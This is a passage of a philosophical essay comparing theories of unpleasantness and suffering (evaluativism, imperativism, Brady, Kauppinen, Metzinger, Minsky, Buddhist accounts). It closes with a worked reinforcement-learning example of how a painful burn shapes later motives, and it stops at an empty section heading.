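Carruthers thinks imperativists must accept that unpleasantness carries information about what is bad for the organism. Natural selection made tissue damage and sickness unpleasant, and learning can make other things unpleasant too, so someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. On most current theories of mental representation, a state represents what it carries information about if that information explains the state's role. So unpleasantness represents badness, whatever else it may do.

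He then argues that this is enough to explain learning. Someone about to eat an apple expects a certain amount of pleasure. If the apple turns out better or worse than expected, the brain raises or lowers the value it has stored for apples. An imperativist could add that the brain also stores the expected strength of a command. Carruthers accepts that this would fit the evidence but thinks it explains nothing further. He makes the same argument about choice, which scientists model by combining the value of each outcome with its likelihood and the effort required. Imperativists therefore need to give a reason to add commands, and he thinks they have mostly offered counterexamples to evaluativism instead.

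He also argues that "Less of me!" doesn't fit the evidence from the brain. It amounts to an instruction to act, so he would expect to find it in areas that prepare actions or maintain goals, namely the premotor cortex and the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex. But negative valence mainly involves the amygdala, the front of the insula and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes.

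Finally, he considers people who pass a gruesome accident. If their horror meant "less of me!", they should look away, but they stare. An evaluativist can say that bad things attract attention because they are worth knowing about.

Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, reject the opening claim. They propose that a mental state describes the world if it carries more information about the world than about what the person will do next, and that it is a command if the reverse is true. Seeing a tree carries a lot of information about the tree and little about what the person will do. An instruction to move the right hand carries a lot of information about the hand's next movement and little about anything else. They also treat a state as more like a command the later it occurs in the process leading from sensation to action. They argue that unpleasantness counts as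 a command on both tests.

A 1976 study by Mower found that the same outside temperature could be pleasant or unpleasant depending on whether the person's body was too hot or too cold. A rating of pleasantness is therefore a poor guide to either the outside temperature or the body's. Other studies find that these feelings strongly affect what people do to warm up or cool down.

An evaluativist can reply that the rating shows whether the outside temperature is good for the body in its current state. Martínez and Barlassina object that this "goodness" is merely a disjunction, either cold on a hot body or heat on a cold one. The objection is weak because both bring the body closer to its normal temperature, which is a single property that an animal has good reason to detect.

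Imperativists can plausibly reply that the command "Less of this!" is more like advice, which a person can overrule, than an instruction to particular muscles or an intention. When a marathon runner hits the wall, the unpleasantness pushes her to stop, but she still intends to finish. So there is no particular reason to look for the command in brain areas that handle movements and goals. Carruthers also gets no support from neuroscientists' claim that the orbitofrontal cortex represents "value", because in decision theory the word just means a measure of preference.

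But this answer weakens their main argument. They called unpleasantness a command because of its close connection with behaviour, though they do say that the connection holds only if other things are equal. The more often people overrule unpleasantness, the less well it predicts what they will do. A similar reply could cover the people at the accident, whose curiosity might outweigh their horror, but people often say that they couldn't help looking because it was so horrible.

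Most of the counterexamples come from *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina, 2020). In one, a general and a saint are both proud of saving a village, and their pride represents what they did as good. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint hates hers because she thinks a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint makes two evaluations, seeing her deed as good and her pride as a betrayal. Barlassina had already objected that she should then feel some pleasure too, but feels none. Since the saint is imaginary, it is hard to know how much weight this objection deserves.

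Barlassina and Hayward cited Ploner's stroke patient, who had an unpleasant feeling but no clear pain, as a case of unpleasantness that is not about anything. Carruthers found that their quotation left out the patient's remark that the feeling came from somewhere "between fingertip and shoulder". So the feeling was about his arm, if only vaguely. The original report also records that he wanted to avoid the feeling, which suggests that unpleasantness can motivate people even without a recognisable pain sensation.

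The two sides also disagree about what people compare when they choose. Carruthers argues that if all choices depend on commands about experiences, then everyone is always trying to obtain experiences for themselves, which makes it hard to explain why people die for a revolution. Barlassina replies that such people typically feel at one with their group, so they can imagine enjoying its future. The studies he cites support the claim that these people feel at one with their group, but don't show that imagined pleasure persuades anyone to die.

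Carruthers makes the stronger case, that unpleasantness carries information about what is bad for us. But he hasn't shown that it isn't also a command, since "Dinner's ready!" can be both a statement and a summons. The dispute matters less for learning than its length suggests, because both sides think that the brain compares how pleasant something was with how pleasant it expected the thing to be, and adjusts what it has stored. They disagree about whether it stores a value or the strength of a command.

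### Three awkward pains

Suppose someone ignores a mild ache in her knee while she reads. If she minds the ache slightly, all the theories can explain this, because her interest in the book can outweigh a weak motive to relieve the ache. If she doesn't mind it at all, and wouldn't bother to take a harmless free pill to remove it, the desire view and imperativism imply that it isn't unpleasant. Cochrane would agree if she isn't responding to it in any way. Carruthers and defenders of the felt-quality view could say that it is still slightly unpleasant, although this would be hard to prove.

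Enjoyed pain comes in at least two kinds. A runner finds her burning legs unpleasant but puts up with them for the fitness and the medal, and she may well accept the same rewards without the pain. All four theories allow for this. A chilli lover wants the burn, so she will refuse the same curry without the heat.

According to the desire view, the chilli lover's burn isn't unpleasant unless she also wants it to stop. A defender of the felt-quality view can say either that the burn has lost its bad feel or that it now has a good one as well. Carruthers points out that a parachute jump can be terrifying or thrilling depending on whether you believe the parachute works, and the belief that chilli is harmless could change a burn in the same way. Reflexive imperativists can say that the burn commands "less of me!" while the thrill commands "more of me!" This works if the burn and the thrill are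 separate experiences, but a single experience that is both pleasant and unpleasant would command both more and less of itself.

Cochrane calls embraced pains "complex and derivative", which doesn't explain them. Enjoyed pain doesn't refute any of the theories of unpleasantness, because their defenders can always say that the pain is no longer unpleasant or that something else outweighs the unpleasantness. To find out which is true, we would need people to rate separately how intense, how unpleasant and how pleasant the pain is.

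An animal that does nothing to escape pain may still want to escape it, so its passivity doesn't show that pain can be unpleasant without motivating. In Martin Seligman's experiments, dogs that had received shocks they couldn't stop later lay down and whimpered through shocks they could have escaped by jumping. They began to escape after an experimenter moved their legs to show them the way out. *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* reasonably concludes that the dogs may have wanted to get away all along without knowing how. Barlassina similarly says that someone who has been miserable for months and has stopped trying to feel better still doesn't want to feel that way.

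All four theories can allow for such cases, because wanting a pain to stop doesn't require being able to stop it. Someone who found a pain awful but no longer wished it gone would be a harder case. Desire theorists and imperativists have to deny that such a person could exist.

| Theory | Could a pain be unpleasant without any motivation? | Could there be motivation without unpleasantness? |
|---|---|---|
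| Felt quality | Yes; the link between them is a further fact | Yes |
| Desire | No; wanting the pain to stop is a motivation | Yes, because people want many things unrelated to how they feel |
| Evaluativism (Carruthers; Mitchell) | Yes. For Carruthers, unpleasantness motivates indirectly, through decisions and attention; for Mitchell, the two come apart only in unusual cases | Yes. Carruthers thinks that the appraisal behind a feeling also triggers urges directly |
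| Failure theory (Cochrane) | No; without a response there is no unpleasantness | Yes, because animals had automatic responses before they had pain |
| Imperativism (Barlassina and Hayward; Martínez) | No, although the person can overrule the command | Yes, as when someone is hungry but doesn't feel bad |

The right-hand column is "yes" for every theory, so on any of them it would be a mistake to infer from avoidance alone that a person or an animal felt bad. The theories differ on whether unpleasantness always motivates. Where the middle column is "no", it does, but the guaranteed motivation concerns only the present pain. The cook wants this burn to stop, but none of the theories guarantees that she will reach for a cloth next week, because her brain would have to store something about the pan.

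## What suffering adds to unpleasantness

The cook didn't seem to be suffering when she held her burnt hand under the tap, but she did when she lay awake at three in the morning. Philosophers, doctors and Buddhist teachers disagree about what had changed. Some think she simply felt worse. Others think she now minded the pain, that it had altered how her life looked to her, or that she could no longer think about anything else.

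If suffering is only a large amount of unpleasantness, a brain that learns from unpleasantness also learns from suffering. But if suffering is a reaction to unpleasantness, the brain could learn from one and not the other.

### More of the same feeling

The simplest view is that suffering is severe or prolonged unpleasantness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld holds a view close to this, defining suffering as "a state of feeling bad overall" (quoted in Brady, *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, 2025). The bioethicist Brent Kious takes this definition to mean that a feeling is suffering if it is worse than being unconscious.

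That threshold seems too low, because for a second or two a stubbed toe is worse than being unconscious. In *The World According to Suffering*, Kauppinen (2019) describes stepping on a Lego block, which hurt a lot but wasn't suffering. By contrast, the muffled hearing caused by fluid in the middle ear is neither painful nor intense, but it can amount to suffering when it persists and spoils both conversation and music. These examples suggest that suffering depends on more than intensity.

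A defender of this view can reply that the muffled hearing lasts much longer, so it may add up to more unpleasantness. But slightly tight shoes worn every day for a year might also add up to more unpleasantness than an hour of agony, and nobody would say the wearer had suffered more. The defender could require each moment to be fairly bad, but that would rule out the muffled hearing as well as the shoes.

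Brady thinks that suffering, like unpleasantness, has no distinctive feeling. He also points out that "disagreeable" might mean that the person has a negative attitude to the feeling. In that case, suffering involves an attitude as well as a feeling.

### Minding the pain

Brady thinks suffering involves an attitude. In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), he proposed that people suffer when they have an unpleasant experience and want, at that moment, not to be having it. On this view, someone can be tired or lonely without suffering, as long as she doesn't mind.

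This is very similar to the desire view of unpleasantness, on which the cook's burn is unpleasant because she wants it to stop. Anyone who accepts both views has to say that they involve different desires, or every unpleasant experience will count as suffering. One desire could be about the sensation in her hand and the other about the whole experience of being in pain. I doubt the cook could tell which of the two she had.

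Massin (2019), in *Suffering Pains*, separates pain from suffering more sharply. He thinks pain is a sensation in the body, while suffering is an emotional reaction to something, such as a pain, a loss or an injustice. He lists four differences. Pains have a location, such as a finger, and suffering does not. Suffering, unlike pain, is about something. People can express their suffering but can only report their pains, just as someone with tinnitus can report the ringing but can express only her annoyance at it. And people can feel compassion for someone's suffering, but not for the pain in her foot.

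Some philosophers deny that pains are literally located in the body. They point out that if your sore finger is in your mouth, it doesn't follow that you have a pain in your mouth. Massin replies that if that finger had a tumour, you wouldn't have a tumour in your mouth either, yet the tumour would certainly be in your finger.

The differences in expression and compassion are less convincing. English speakers talk about cries of pain, and we would insist that these are really cries of suffering only if we already accepted the theory. Massin derives the difference in compassion from the difference in expression, so if the difference in expression fails, the difference in compassion loses its main support.

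By "pain" he means a state of the body, not an experience, which conflicts with the IASP definition. He accepts the surprising consequence that people with phantom limb pain have no pain in the missing limb, because there is no limb for it to be in. They are hallucinating a pain, but their suffering is real, just as someone who hallucinates a tarantula is really afraid.

Massin thinks suffering is the correct reaction to pain, as fear is to danger. People suffer because pain feels bad. He uses this to reinterpret pain asymbolia. One of the patients Schilder and Stengel described in 1928 said "Thank you, this was very good, it hurts a lot". Massin takes such remarks literally and concludes that the pain feels bad to these patients, but that they don't suffer from it. Grahek and Bain think the patients' pain is not unpleasant at all. A few translated remarks can't settle this, because "it hurts"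 may just be what people say about pinpricks. Massin also writes elsewhere in the paper that no one could inflict pain on an asymbolic person, which doesn't fit his interpretation.

Massin distinguishes between a pain feeling bad and a person suffering from it. Massin answers the objection that these are the same by pointing out that people can sense that a joke is funny without being amused, and that a piece of music can still sound beautiful to them when they have heard it too often to enjoy it. These comparisons show that the distinction makes sense, but they fit severe pain less well, because it is much harder to ignore than a joke or a piece of music.

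Massin also says that suffering is itself unpleasant. If he is right, a person in pain usually feels two unpleasant things, the pain and an emotion about it. When an experimenter asks how unpleasant a pain was, the volunteer's answer may combine the two.

### A changed world and a threatened person

Grief is a problem for the view that people suffer when they want a feeling to stop. Kauppinen imagines a mother whose child has died. She is suffering terribly, but she may not want her grief to end, because it seems to her the right response. She wants her child back. Brady could say that she does want the grief to end but also has a higher-order desire for it to continue. Kauppinen thinks that nobody would attribute the first desire to her except to save the theory, and I agree.

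He thinks that suffering changes how a person's whole situation appears to her. Her situation seems to need some change, and she wants that change, but it seems beyond her power. This is suffering when it is pervasive, either because it affects nearly everything she sees or because her thoughts keep returning to one thing.

Kauppinen quotes the philosopher Havi Carel, who has a lung disease that leaves her chronically breathless. A bicycle no longer looks to her like an invitation to spend an afternoon outdoors, and her hiking boots have become too heavy to wear. His own example is an infected wisdom tooth, which left him unable to think about anything else and made his children's everyday requests infuriating. If an equally painful sensation had left his view of things unchanged, he says, he would not have been suffering. Like Massin, he thinks suffering adds a second unpleasant state to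 the pain.

One objection is that some people who suffer are so severely depressed that they have no desires left, not even for things to be different. Kauppinen doubts this. He says that someone with no wish for change would have become resigned to her condition and would no longer be suffering. That doesn't seem to follow, since she might later remember that time as the worst of her life.

Suffering probably doesn't require a sense of helplessness either. A woman in labour may turn down an epidural that she could have at any time, and still suffer. Kauppinen could reply that she can't have both the birth she wants and relief from the pain, so part of her situation is still beyond her control. But something similar is true of almost anyone in pain, so this lack of control wouldn't distinguish suffering from pain.

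The best-known account of suffering in medicine comes from the American physician Eric Cassell, who defined it in 1982 as a "state of severe distress associated with events that threaten the intactness of a person". In his account, suffering begins when someone perceives that she is about to be destroyed as a person, and ends when the threat has passed or she has become whole again in some other way. Kious interprets "intactness" in terms of what people care about. For example, a woman may suffer from losing her hair because it is part of who she is. Cohen and colleagues' definition of pain-related suffering, which fits the sleepless cook, closely resembles Cassell's.

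Cassell's account explains why a mild back pain that a patient thinks is cancer can cause more suffering than a worse one she thinks is a strain. But Kauppinen thinks it is far too strong to include disintegration, or the threat of it, in the definition. Someone with a severe toothache and a dental appointment the next morning is suffering, even if it never occurs to her that she might fall apart as a person.

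### Being unable to step back

Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, puts the self at the centre in a different way. He proposes four conditions that anything must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious. People in deep comas or dreamless sleep do not suffer.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the bad state as its own.
- The state has negative valence. The creature need not understand its own preferences, as long as it wants the experience to end.
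- The state is "transparent", which means that the creature can't experience it as something its own mind is representing. The awfulness of the pain seems simply real.

Metzinger thinks the essence of suffering is having to identify with a bad state and being unable to detach from it. This comes from the self-model and transparency together. Transparency is about how things seem, whatever the person believes. The cook may know that her brain constructs the burning sensation, but it still feels like a plain fact about her hand.

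An itch meets all four conditions, but few people would call it suffering. Metzinger does not claim the conditions are jointly sufficient, so he could say an itch lacks something else that suffering requires. But he also says the smallest unit of suffering is a single moment of negative experience that belongs to the self-model, which suggests that an itch is a very small amount of suffering.

His introductory description of suffering is even broader, covering any state that people would not choose to experience. He connects this with a pilot study in which his group texted philosophy students ten times a day for a week. Each time, the students had to decide whether they would want to relive, in an eternal afterlife, the moment just before the text. They said yes to an average of 11.8 moments each, about 31% of those they judged, which implies that they judged only about 38 of the 70.

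Metzinger says that these results are exploratory and don't count as significant. They also measure something much milder than suffering. A student waiting for a bus might not want to relive that moment for ever, but she may not want it to stop either.

### Losing control of one's thoughts

*From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft chapter of Marvin Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*, describes suffering as a process that takes over the mind. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used "pain" for the sensations that come from an injury, "hurting" for their early effects, and "suffering" for what happens when those effects spread.

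Minsky's example is a woman called Joan, who has hurt her knee and has a report to finish. The pain gives her an urgent goal, to get rid of it, that suppresses her other goals. If she succeeds, she goes back to work, but if she doesn't, the pain interferes with more and more of her thinking. She notices that she can't concentrate, worries about missing a trip, and becomes more distressed. Minsky calls this spreading disruption a cascade.

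He admitted that it would be hard to demonstrate such cascades, but expected better brain scanners to reveal them. Until then, his evidence was the variety of complaints people make when they suffer, including dread of becoming helpless, shame at being a burden to friends, and annoyance at being unable to think. These complaints suggest that suffering involves many parts of a person's life, but they don't show that one spreading process causes them all.

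Minsky thought that the discomfort of suffering was largely the disruption itself. But he pointed out that pleasure also narrows people's attention and makes it hard to think about anything else. Someone who has just fallen in love may get no work done for a week and be happy about it. So for disruption to amount to suffering, either it has to begin with something unpleasant or the person has to mind losing control. Minsky partly accepted this, since he said that a major component of suffering is frustration at losing the freedom to choose one's thoughts.

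A simpler proposal is that suffering is displeasure plus involuntary attention to it. A headache that keeps pulling your attention back is suffering, but an ache you can easily ignore isn't. According to this proposal, wanting the pain to stop results from these two ingredients and isn't a third one. You want even the mild ache to stop whenever you think about it.

The attention has to be involuntary, because dwelling on a headache is unpleasant. If people attended only to things that had been rewarding to attend to, they would soon stop noticing their headaches. Instead, they learn tricks for distracting themselves, which often fail.

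One reply is that unpleasantness can also force attention away. Someone who dreads a letter from the hospital may find herself thinking about anything but the letter. On this alternative, what matters is that unpleasantness pulls attention, whether toward itself or away, and wanting may simply be that pull. Defenders of the original proposal answer that a beeping watch grabs your attention without making you want anything. That is true, but psychologists distinguish attention captured by a sudden noise from attention captured by things because they matter to us, and the alternative is about the second kind.

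The letter example still seems to favour the original proposal. If the woman never thinks about the letter and feels fine, it would be odd to say that it is making her suffer. If she is suffering, it is probably because she still feels dread despite her efforts.

Whichever version is right, how unpleasant a feeling is and how strongly it holds attention may vary independently. A mosquito bite can be hard to ignore without being very unpleasant. This makes suffering hard to put on a single scale, because someone would have to decide how to combine the two.

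### The second arrow

A Buddhist parable compares an ordinary person in pain to a man hit by two arrows. The first arrow is the pain, and the second is the person's reaction to it. Nobody can avoid the first arrow altogether, but the Buddha taught that people can learn to avoid the second.

On this view, suffering comes from craving and aversion, not from pain. Aversion here is the sense that one can't be all right until the pain stops, which is more than a preference that it stop. Someone without aversion who had a knife wound would still go to the hospital, but she wouldn't find her situation intolerable on the way there.

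People sometimes express the idea as a formula:

suffering = pain × resistance

The formula implies that someone who doesn't resist pain doesn't suffer, however strong the pain is. But it also implies that there is no suffering without pain, which people who hold this view usually reject. On their account, a drug addict craving his next dose suffers even if nothing hurts.

English speakers may object that unbearable pain just is suffering, whether or not the person also resists it. A good example is Channa, a sick monk in an early Buddhist discourse, who says that his headache feels like a strong man drilling into his head with a sharp point, and that he no longer wishes to live. The Buddha later says that Channa will not be reborn, which implies that Channa was enlightened and therefore free of suffering. If Channa's condition wasn't suffering, then the end of suffering that the Buddha promised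 is much less than most people would expect.

Defenders reply that Channa was still better off without the second arrow. They also say that "suffering" is an imperfect translation of the Pali word *dukkha*, which some translate as "unsatisfactoriness". This reasonably answers the charge of false advertising, but in making this reply they concede that the first arrow alone can be bad enough to make someone want to die. The second arrow is therefore a plausible account of one thing that makes pain worse, but not of everything English speakers call suffering.

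### Whether suffering has to be felt

All these accounts treat suffering as an experience, but some philosophers think people can suffer without feeling anything bad. Jennifer Corns defines suffering as significant disruption to a person's agency, which includes her ability to function as an animal, a thinker and a member of society. On this view, a manager whose colleagues are secretly undermining him suffers even if he never finds out. Tyler Tate and Robert Pearlman say a billionaire driven by greed who seldom sees his family is probably suffering, even if he disagrees.

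Corns appeals to ordinary usage, since we say that someone "suffered" a financial loss or a defeat as readily as a headache. Brady replies that we also say a shoreline suffers erosion. A shoreline has no agency to disrupt, so if ordinary usage counts against his view, it counts against hers too. Tate thinks the word has two senses, which seems the most natural conclusion.

Brady then offers an argument he considers decisive. Philosophers like Corns choose some objective good, such as agency or flourishing, and define suffering as whatever disrupts it. But some suffering promotes that good. Remorse, for example, makes people apologise and put things right more reliably than the mere belief that they ought to. Pain gets people to protect an injury better than seeing the injury does, and Brady mentions that Paul Brand tried and failed to build a painless warning system for bodily damage. If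 pain and remorse can be suffering while they promote agency, suffering can't be the disruption of agency.

Tate would deny that useful pains are suffering. He says that when a parent swats a child's hand away from an electrical outlet, we don't think the child suffers. Brady replies that grief belongs to a good human life and is obviously suffering.

Corns accepts that suffering can be good for someone overall. For example, hunger disrupts a dangerously obese person's agency as a living thing, but it may still be better for her to go hungry. Brady replies that she benefits from not eating rather than from the hunger, and that if a pill could remove the hunger, she should take it. Corns also thinks remorse is sometimes appropriate because it disrupts a wrongdoer's life until he makes amends. Brady thinks a person who feels remorse is exercising his agency well, so remorse doesn't disrupt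 it in the relevant sense.

I don't think the argument is decisive, because the same thing can both damage and promote a good. An operation, for example, injures someone's body but makes her healthier. Brady accepts that grief disrupts people's careers and enjoyment, so Corns can say that this disruption makes grief suffering, even though grief is also part of a good life.

A simpler objection is that general anaesthesia shuts down a patient's agency for hours, yet doctors use it to prevent suffering. Corns might say that anaesthesia doesn't disrupt the agency of a patient who has agreed to it. But paramedics sometimes sedate a badly injured person who can't consent, and most people would say that her suffering stops when she loses consciousness, not that it gets worse.

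People use "suffer" even for misfortunes that nobody feels. This sense of the word doesn't require any unpleasantness, so it adds nothing to unpleasantness and is irrelevant to a theory on which the brain learns from how bad things feel.

### Four cases

The accounts of felt suffering roughly agree about the sleepless cook, so the table compares them on four cases that distinguish them better. These are a marathon runner with burning legs, a grieving person with no bodily pain, an infant or simple animal in severe pain, and a meditator who reports pain without distress. Most entries are inferences, because few of the writers discuss all four cases.

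| What suffering is | Runner | Grieving person | Infant or simple animal | Meditator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or prolonged unpleasantness | Yes, if it is bad enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the pain is still very unpleasant |
| Minding an unpleasant experience | Yes, if she wants the burning to stop | Only if he wants the grief to stop | Yes, if it can want a feeling to stop | No |
| An emotional reaction | Yes, if the pain distresses her | Yes | Yes, if it can react emotionally to the pain | No |
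| A change in how the world appears | Only if the pain spoils the race for her | Yes | Yes | No |
| A threat to the person | Usually not | Yes, if he feels he has lost part of himself | No | No |
| Identification with a bad state | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if it has a conscious self-model | No, if she can detach herself from the pain |
| A takeover of thought | Not while she can override the pain | Yes | Unclear | No |
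| Displeasure and involuntary attention | Yes, when she can't ignore it | Yes | Yes | No, if she chooses where to direct her attention |
| Resistance to what is happening | Not if she accepts the pain | Yes, if he can't accept the loss | Yes | No |

The accounts disagree about whether the runner is suffering, because she wants her legs to stop burning but doesn't want to stop running. Minsky mentions runners as people who can override pain and keep control of the rest of their minds. In the last few miles she may lose that control and think only about her legs. Under most of the accounts, she would then have started to suffer, although she could still end the pain by stopping.

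To explain grief, Minsky suggested that parts of a person's mind become specialised for sharing ideas with someone she loves, and that after that person dies, signals from those parts get no response, much like signals to a lost limb. This might explain why grief lasts so long, but not why it feels bad.

The meditator counts as suffering only if suffering is a matter of degree and her pain is still very unpleasant. Minsky quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that people who study their own pains closely find "no room left to mind them", at least until they get bored. So most people may be able to have something like the meditator's experience for a few minutes. But "pain without distress" could mean that her pain is no longer unpleasant, or that it is as unpleasant as ever but she doesn't mind it.

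### Infants and animals

Cassell's account is the only one of these that clearly rules out suffering in infants. According to Tate, whom Brady quotes, Cassell thinks that suffering requires an injury or threat to personhood, and that personhood requires language, agency, a sense of time, a vision of the future and the ability to find meaning in events. Newborns, children with severe cognitive impairments and simple animals don't meet these criteria.

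Critics say that Brady's own account has the same problem, because an infant can't have desires about its own mental states. He replies that infants want warmth, which depends partly on how they feel. If they can want that, he sees no reason why they couldn't want an unpleasant feeling to stop. The reply is incomplete, because a kitten that crawls towards a radiator may want to be near the radiator without wanting anything about its feelings. But it would be enough for Brady if the kitten wanted the cold feeling to go away, which doesn't require the concept of a feeling.

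Kauppinen has less difficulty, because he thinks a creature can see its situation as calling for action without any concept of good or bad. He cites experiments suggesting that small babies and frogs respond to what their surroundings allow them to do. A creature like this could suffer if it also felt a desire to get away and couldn't. Metzinger requires a conscious self-model, but a rudimentary one may be enough. He also thinks it plausible that many simple animals have transparent experiences. Because nobody knows whether his four conditions are sufficient, he recommends treating anything that meets them as though it can suffer.

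Minsky's account is harder to apply. He speculated that chronic suffering is like a programming bug, because reactions to pain evolved long before modern human intelligence, when disrupting an animal's other thoughts did little harm. Simple animals might therefore suffer less than people, since they have fewer plans to disrupt. But if suffering depends on the proportion of the mind that pain takes over, a newborn in severe pain may suffer as completely as anyone can.

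Most people are more confident that a baby screaming in agony is suffering than of any theory of suffering, and Kauppinen treats the baby's suffering as one of the facts that a theory has to fit. Cassell's account excludes infants and animals, which counts heavily against it if he meant to explain what people ordinarily mean by "suffering". As Brady notes, people justify giving anaesthetics to very young children by saying that they would otherwise suffer. On Cassell's definition that reason would be false, although the pain would be just as unpleasant and would be reason enough. The exclusion matters less if Cassell meant to describe a kind of distress that doctors were failing to notice in their patients.

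## How painful events become motives

When a cook burns her hand on a hot pan, the burn hurts most in the first few seconds, but she may not have to decide whether to fetch a cloth until the following week, when nothing hurts. If the burn influences that decision, her brain must have stored something about the pan, or about reaching for it. To claim that she learned from how bad the burn felt is to claim that the feeling determined the size of that stored quantity.

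### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Motives come from credit assignment. After a reward or a punishment, the brain strengthens or weakens earlier actions, thoughts or cues, and these changes shape what a person later wants and avoids.
2. The punishment signal behind these changes is an evaluation of what has happened, not the raw output of the nociceptors.
3. People feel this evaluation as unpleasantness.
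4. The brain stores what it learns about different goods and harms on one scale, so it can weigh a burn against a meal.
5. So the resulting motivational currency tracks how unpleasant painful events felt, and not how strongly the nociceptors fired.

Suffering doesn't appear in the argument, so a conclusion about it would need a further premise, such as that suffering is just severe unpleasantness.

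Each premise needs its own evidence. The claim about credit assignment requires avoidance to grow and fade as learning models predict, for example by growing more after a surprising burn than after an expected one. The claim can't cover every motive, because newborns pull away from their first pinprick and many people avoid hot stoves because a parent told them to.

To show that the punishment signal is an evaluation, experimenters have to change how bad an event is without changing the damage signals and see whether learning changes too. Several laboratories have tried this. The claim about feeling is true only if ratings of unpleasantness rise and fall with whatever signal drives the learning, so a person who learned normally from a pain that didn't bother her would be evidence against it. The claim about a single scale requires that people and animals make consistent trade-offs between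 pain and unlike things, such as money.

The claim about feeling is the hardest to support. A brain could evaluate damage and learn from the evaluation without feeling anything. The other three premises would then be true, but the conclusion would not follow.

"Tracks" also allows for other influences on the aversion. How strongly the cook avoids the pan depends partly on how often it has burned her. The claim is that, other things being equal, a burn that felt worse leaves a stronger aversion.

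### A worked example

In *Pain*, Seymour (2019) asks how someone who takes five actions and then feels pain could know which one was the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Seymour thinks the brain solves it much as machines do in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines can learn from rewards and punishments.

The method uses two quantities. The reward, r, is what the learner receives at a particular moment, and a punishment is a negative reward. The value, V, of a situation is the learner's forecast of all the reward still to come from there, with later rewards counting for less. Each time the learner moves from one situation to the next, it compares its old forecast with what it now has reason to expect, and corrects the forecast:

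error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + α × error

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next situation's value counts now, and α is the fraction of the error the learner corrects each time. A negative error means things went worse than expected.

Suppose the cook is in the kitchen, reaches for the pan and burns her hand. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both situations start with a value of 0. Her nociceptors produce a signal of strength 10, which her brain evaluates as a punishment of −8.

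The first time, nothing bad happens between entering the kitchen and reaching for the pan, so the kitchen's value stays at 0. Then the pan burns her. The error is −8, and the value of reaching for the pan changes by half of that, to −4.

The second time, her forecast worsens before she touches anything. As she reaches out, the error is 0.9 × (−4) − 0 = −3.6, which lowers the kitchen's value to −1.8. She already expects −4 from reaching for the pan, so the error when she is burned is only −8 − (−4) = −4, and the value of reaching falls to −6. With more burns, the values of the kitchen and of reaching approach −7.2 and −8. The prediction of pain spreads from the burn to the events before it, without her having to remember the whole sequence.

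Now suppose the cook had taken a hypothetical opioid that dulls only how bad the burns feel. Her nociceptors still produce a signal of 10, but the punishment is −1. A week later, the drug has worn off and a meal worth +3 is in the pan.

| What the cook learned from | r | Kitchen after two burns | Reaching for the pan after two burns | Reaching for the pan, plus the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated punishment, no drug | −8 | −1.8 | −6 | −3: she refuses |
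| Evaluated punishment, with the opioid | −1 | −0.225 | −0.75 | +2.25: she takes it |
| Raw nociception, with or without the opioid | −10 | −2.25 | −7.5 | −4.5: she refuses |

The undrugged cook may still walk over to the stove and then stop at the pan, because from the kitchen the meal is one step away and worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which outweighs the kitchen's value of −1.8. A third burn would lower that value to −3.6, and she would then refuse the meal as soon as she came in.

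This example illustrates the premise that the punishment signal is an evaluation, but doesn't prove it. The two cooks learn different things only because the example assumes that the drug changes r. If the brain learned from raw nociception, as in the last row, the drug would make no difference. The example also adds the meal to the value of reaching for the pan, which assumes that the brain weighs food and burns on one scale. Real opioids such as morphine are less selective than the drug in the example.

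### Seymour's model of pain

Seymour argues that pain evolved largely as a teaching signal. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling the hand away limits that burn, but most of the benefit comes from avoiding hot stoves afterwards. In his model, the brain uses nociceptive input to construct an internal reinforcement signal, which he calls "pain". He compares the difference between nociceptive input and pain to the difference between the taste of food and the reward of eating it.

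If pain is a teaching signal, its strength should depend on more than damage. Seymour predicts that a brief pain will be stronger when the person has more to gain from learning about it, because they are uncertain about it, can do something about it and are likely to experience it again. Long-lasting pain should behave differently, because the person then needs to learn about relief. He cites experiments in which continuing pain became weaker when relief was uncertain but controllable.

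A pain's expected consequences also affect how aversive it is. When a harmful stimulus reliably came before food, Pavlov's dogs stopped showing aversive responses to it and reacted only as if they expected food. Seymour explains this by treating a pain's aversiveness as the sum of how bad it is in itself and how good or bad its expected consequences are, so a pain that predicts more pain is more aversive.

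These findings support the view that the brain evaluates nociceptive signals before learning from them. But they also make the evaluation a less direct measure of harm, since two identical burns could hurt differently only because one was more informative. Seymour mostly treats pain as a single quantity, so we can't tell from his model whether the brain learns from pain's intensity or its unpleasantness. He separates the two mainly to explain how the brain can suppress pain without losing the information it carries.

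A further complication is that several systems learn from harm, or respond to it, at once:

- Innate responses, such as withdrawal and freezing, start within a few hundred milliseconds.
- Pavlovian learning attaches such responses to cues that predict pain, so the cook might flinch at the sight of the pan.
- Instrumental learning changes which actions she takes, and can turn fetching a cloth into a habit.
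- Cognitive learning builds a model of what causes what, so she can work out that any pan straight from the oven will burn her.

Seymour says that these systems need not all use the same reinforcement signal. Innate responses have to be fast, so they depend closely on the earliest nociceptive input, while conscious pain is an input to the cognitive system. The cook might flinch because of one signal and plan how to avoid the pan because of another. If so, the premise that people feel the punishment signal as unpleasantness might hold only for the signal that guides her planning.

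He thinks conscious pain must at least affect cognitive learning. He argues that even if it were an "epiphenomenon" of neural processing, people who perceived it would still avoid it in future if they could. This argument fails if "epiphenomenon" has its usual philosophical meaning of something that has no effects, because such an experience couldn't make anyone avoid anything. If he only means that conscious pain arose as a by-product of something else, it could still influence behaviour, but he needs evidence that it does.

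*Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) collects 13 proposals about what makes a state feel good or bad, including Seymour's model. Another, which Campero takes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, is that information about many of the body's needs can affect planned choices only through conscious pleasure and displeasure. If this is true, the cook's plans depend on what she felt, as the argument requires. But a third proposal treats pain as a burden that competing plans in the brain bear as a signal of the confidence in them, separately from any reward the outcome brings, which would make the feeling different from the punishment signal.

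### Byrnes on motivational valence

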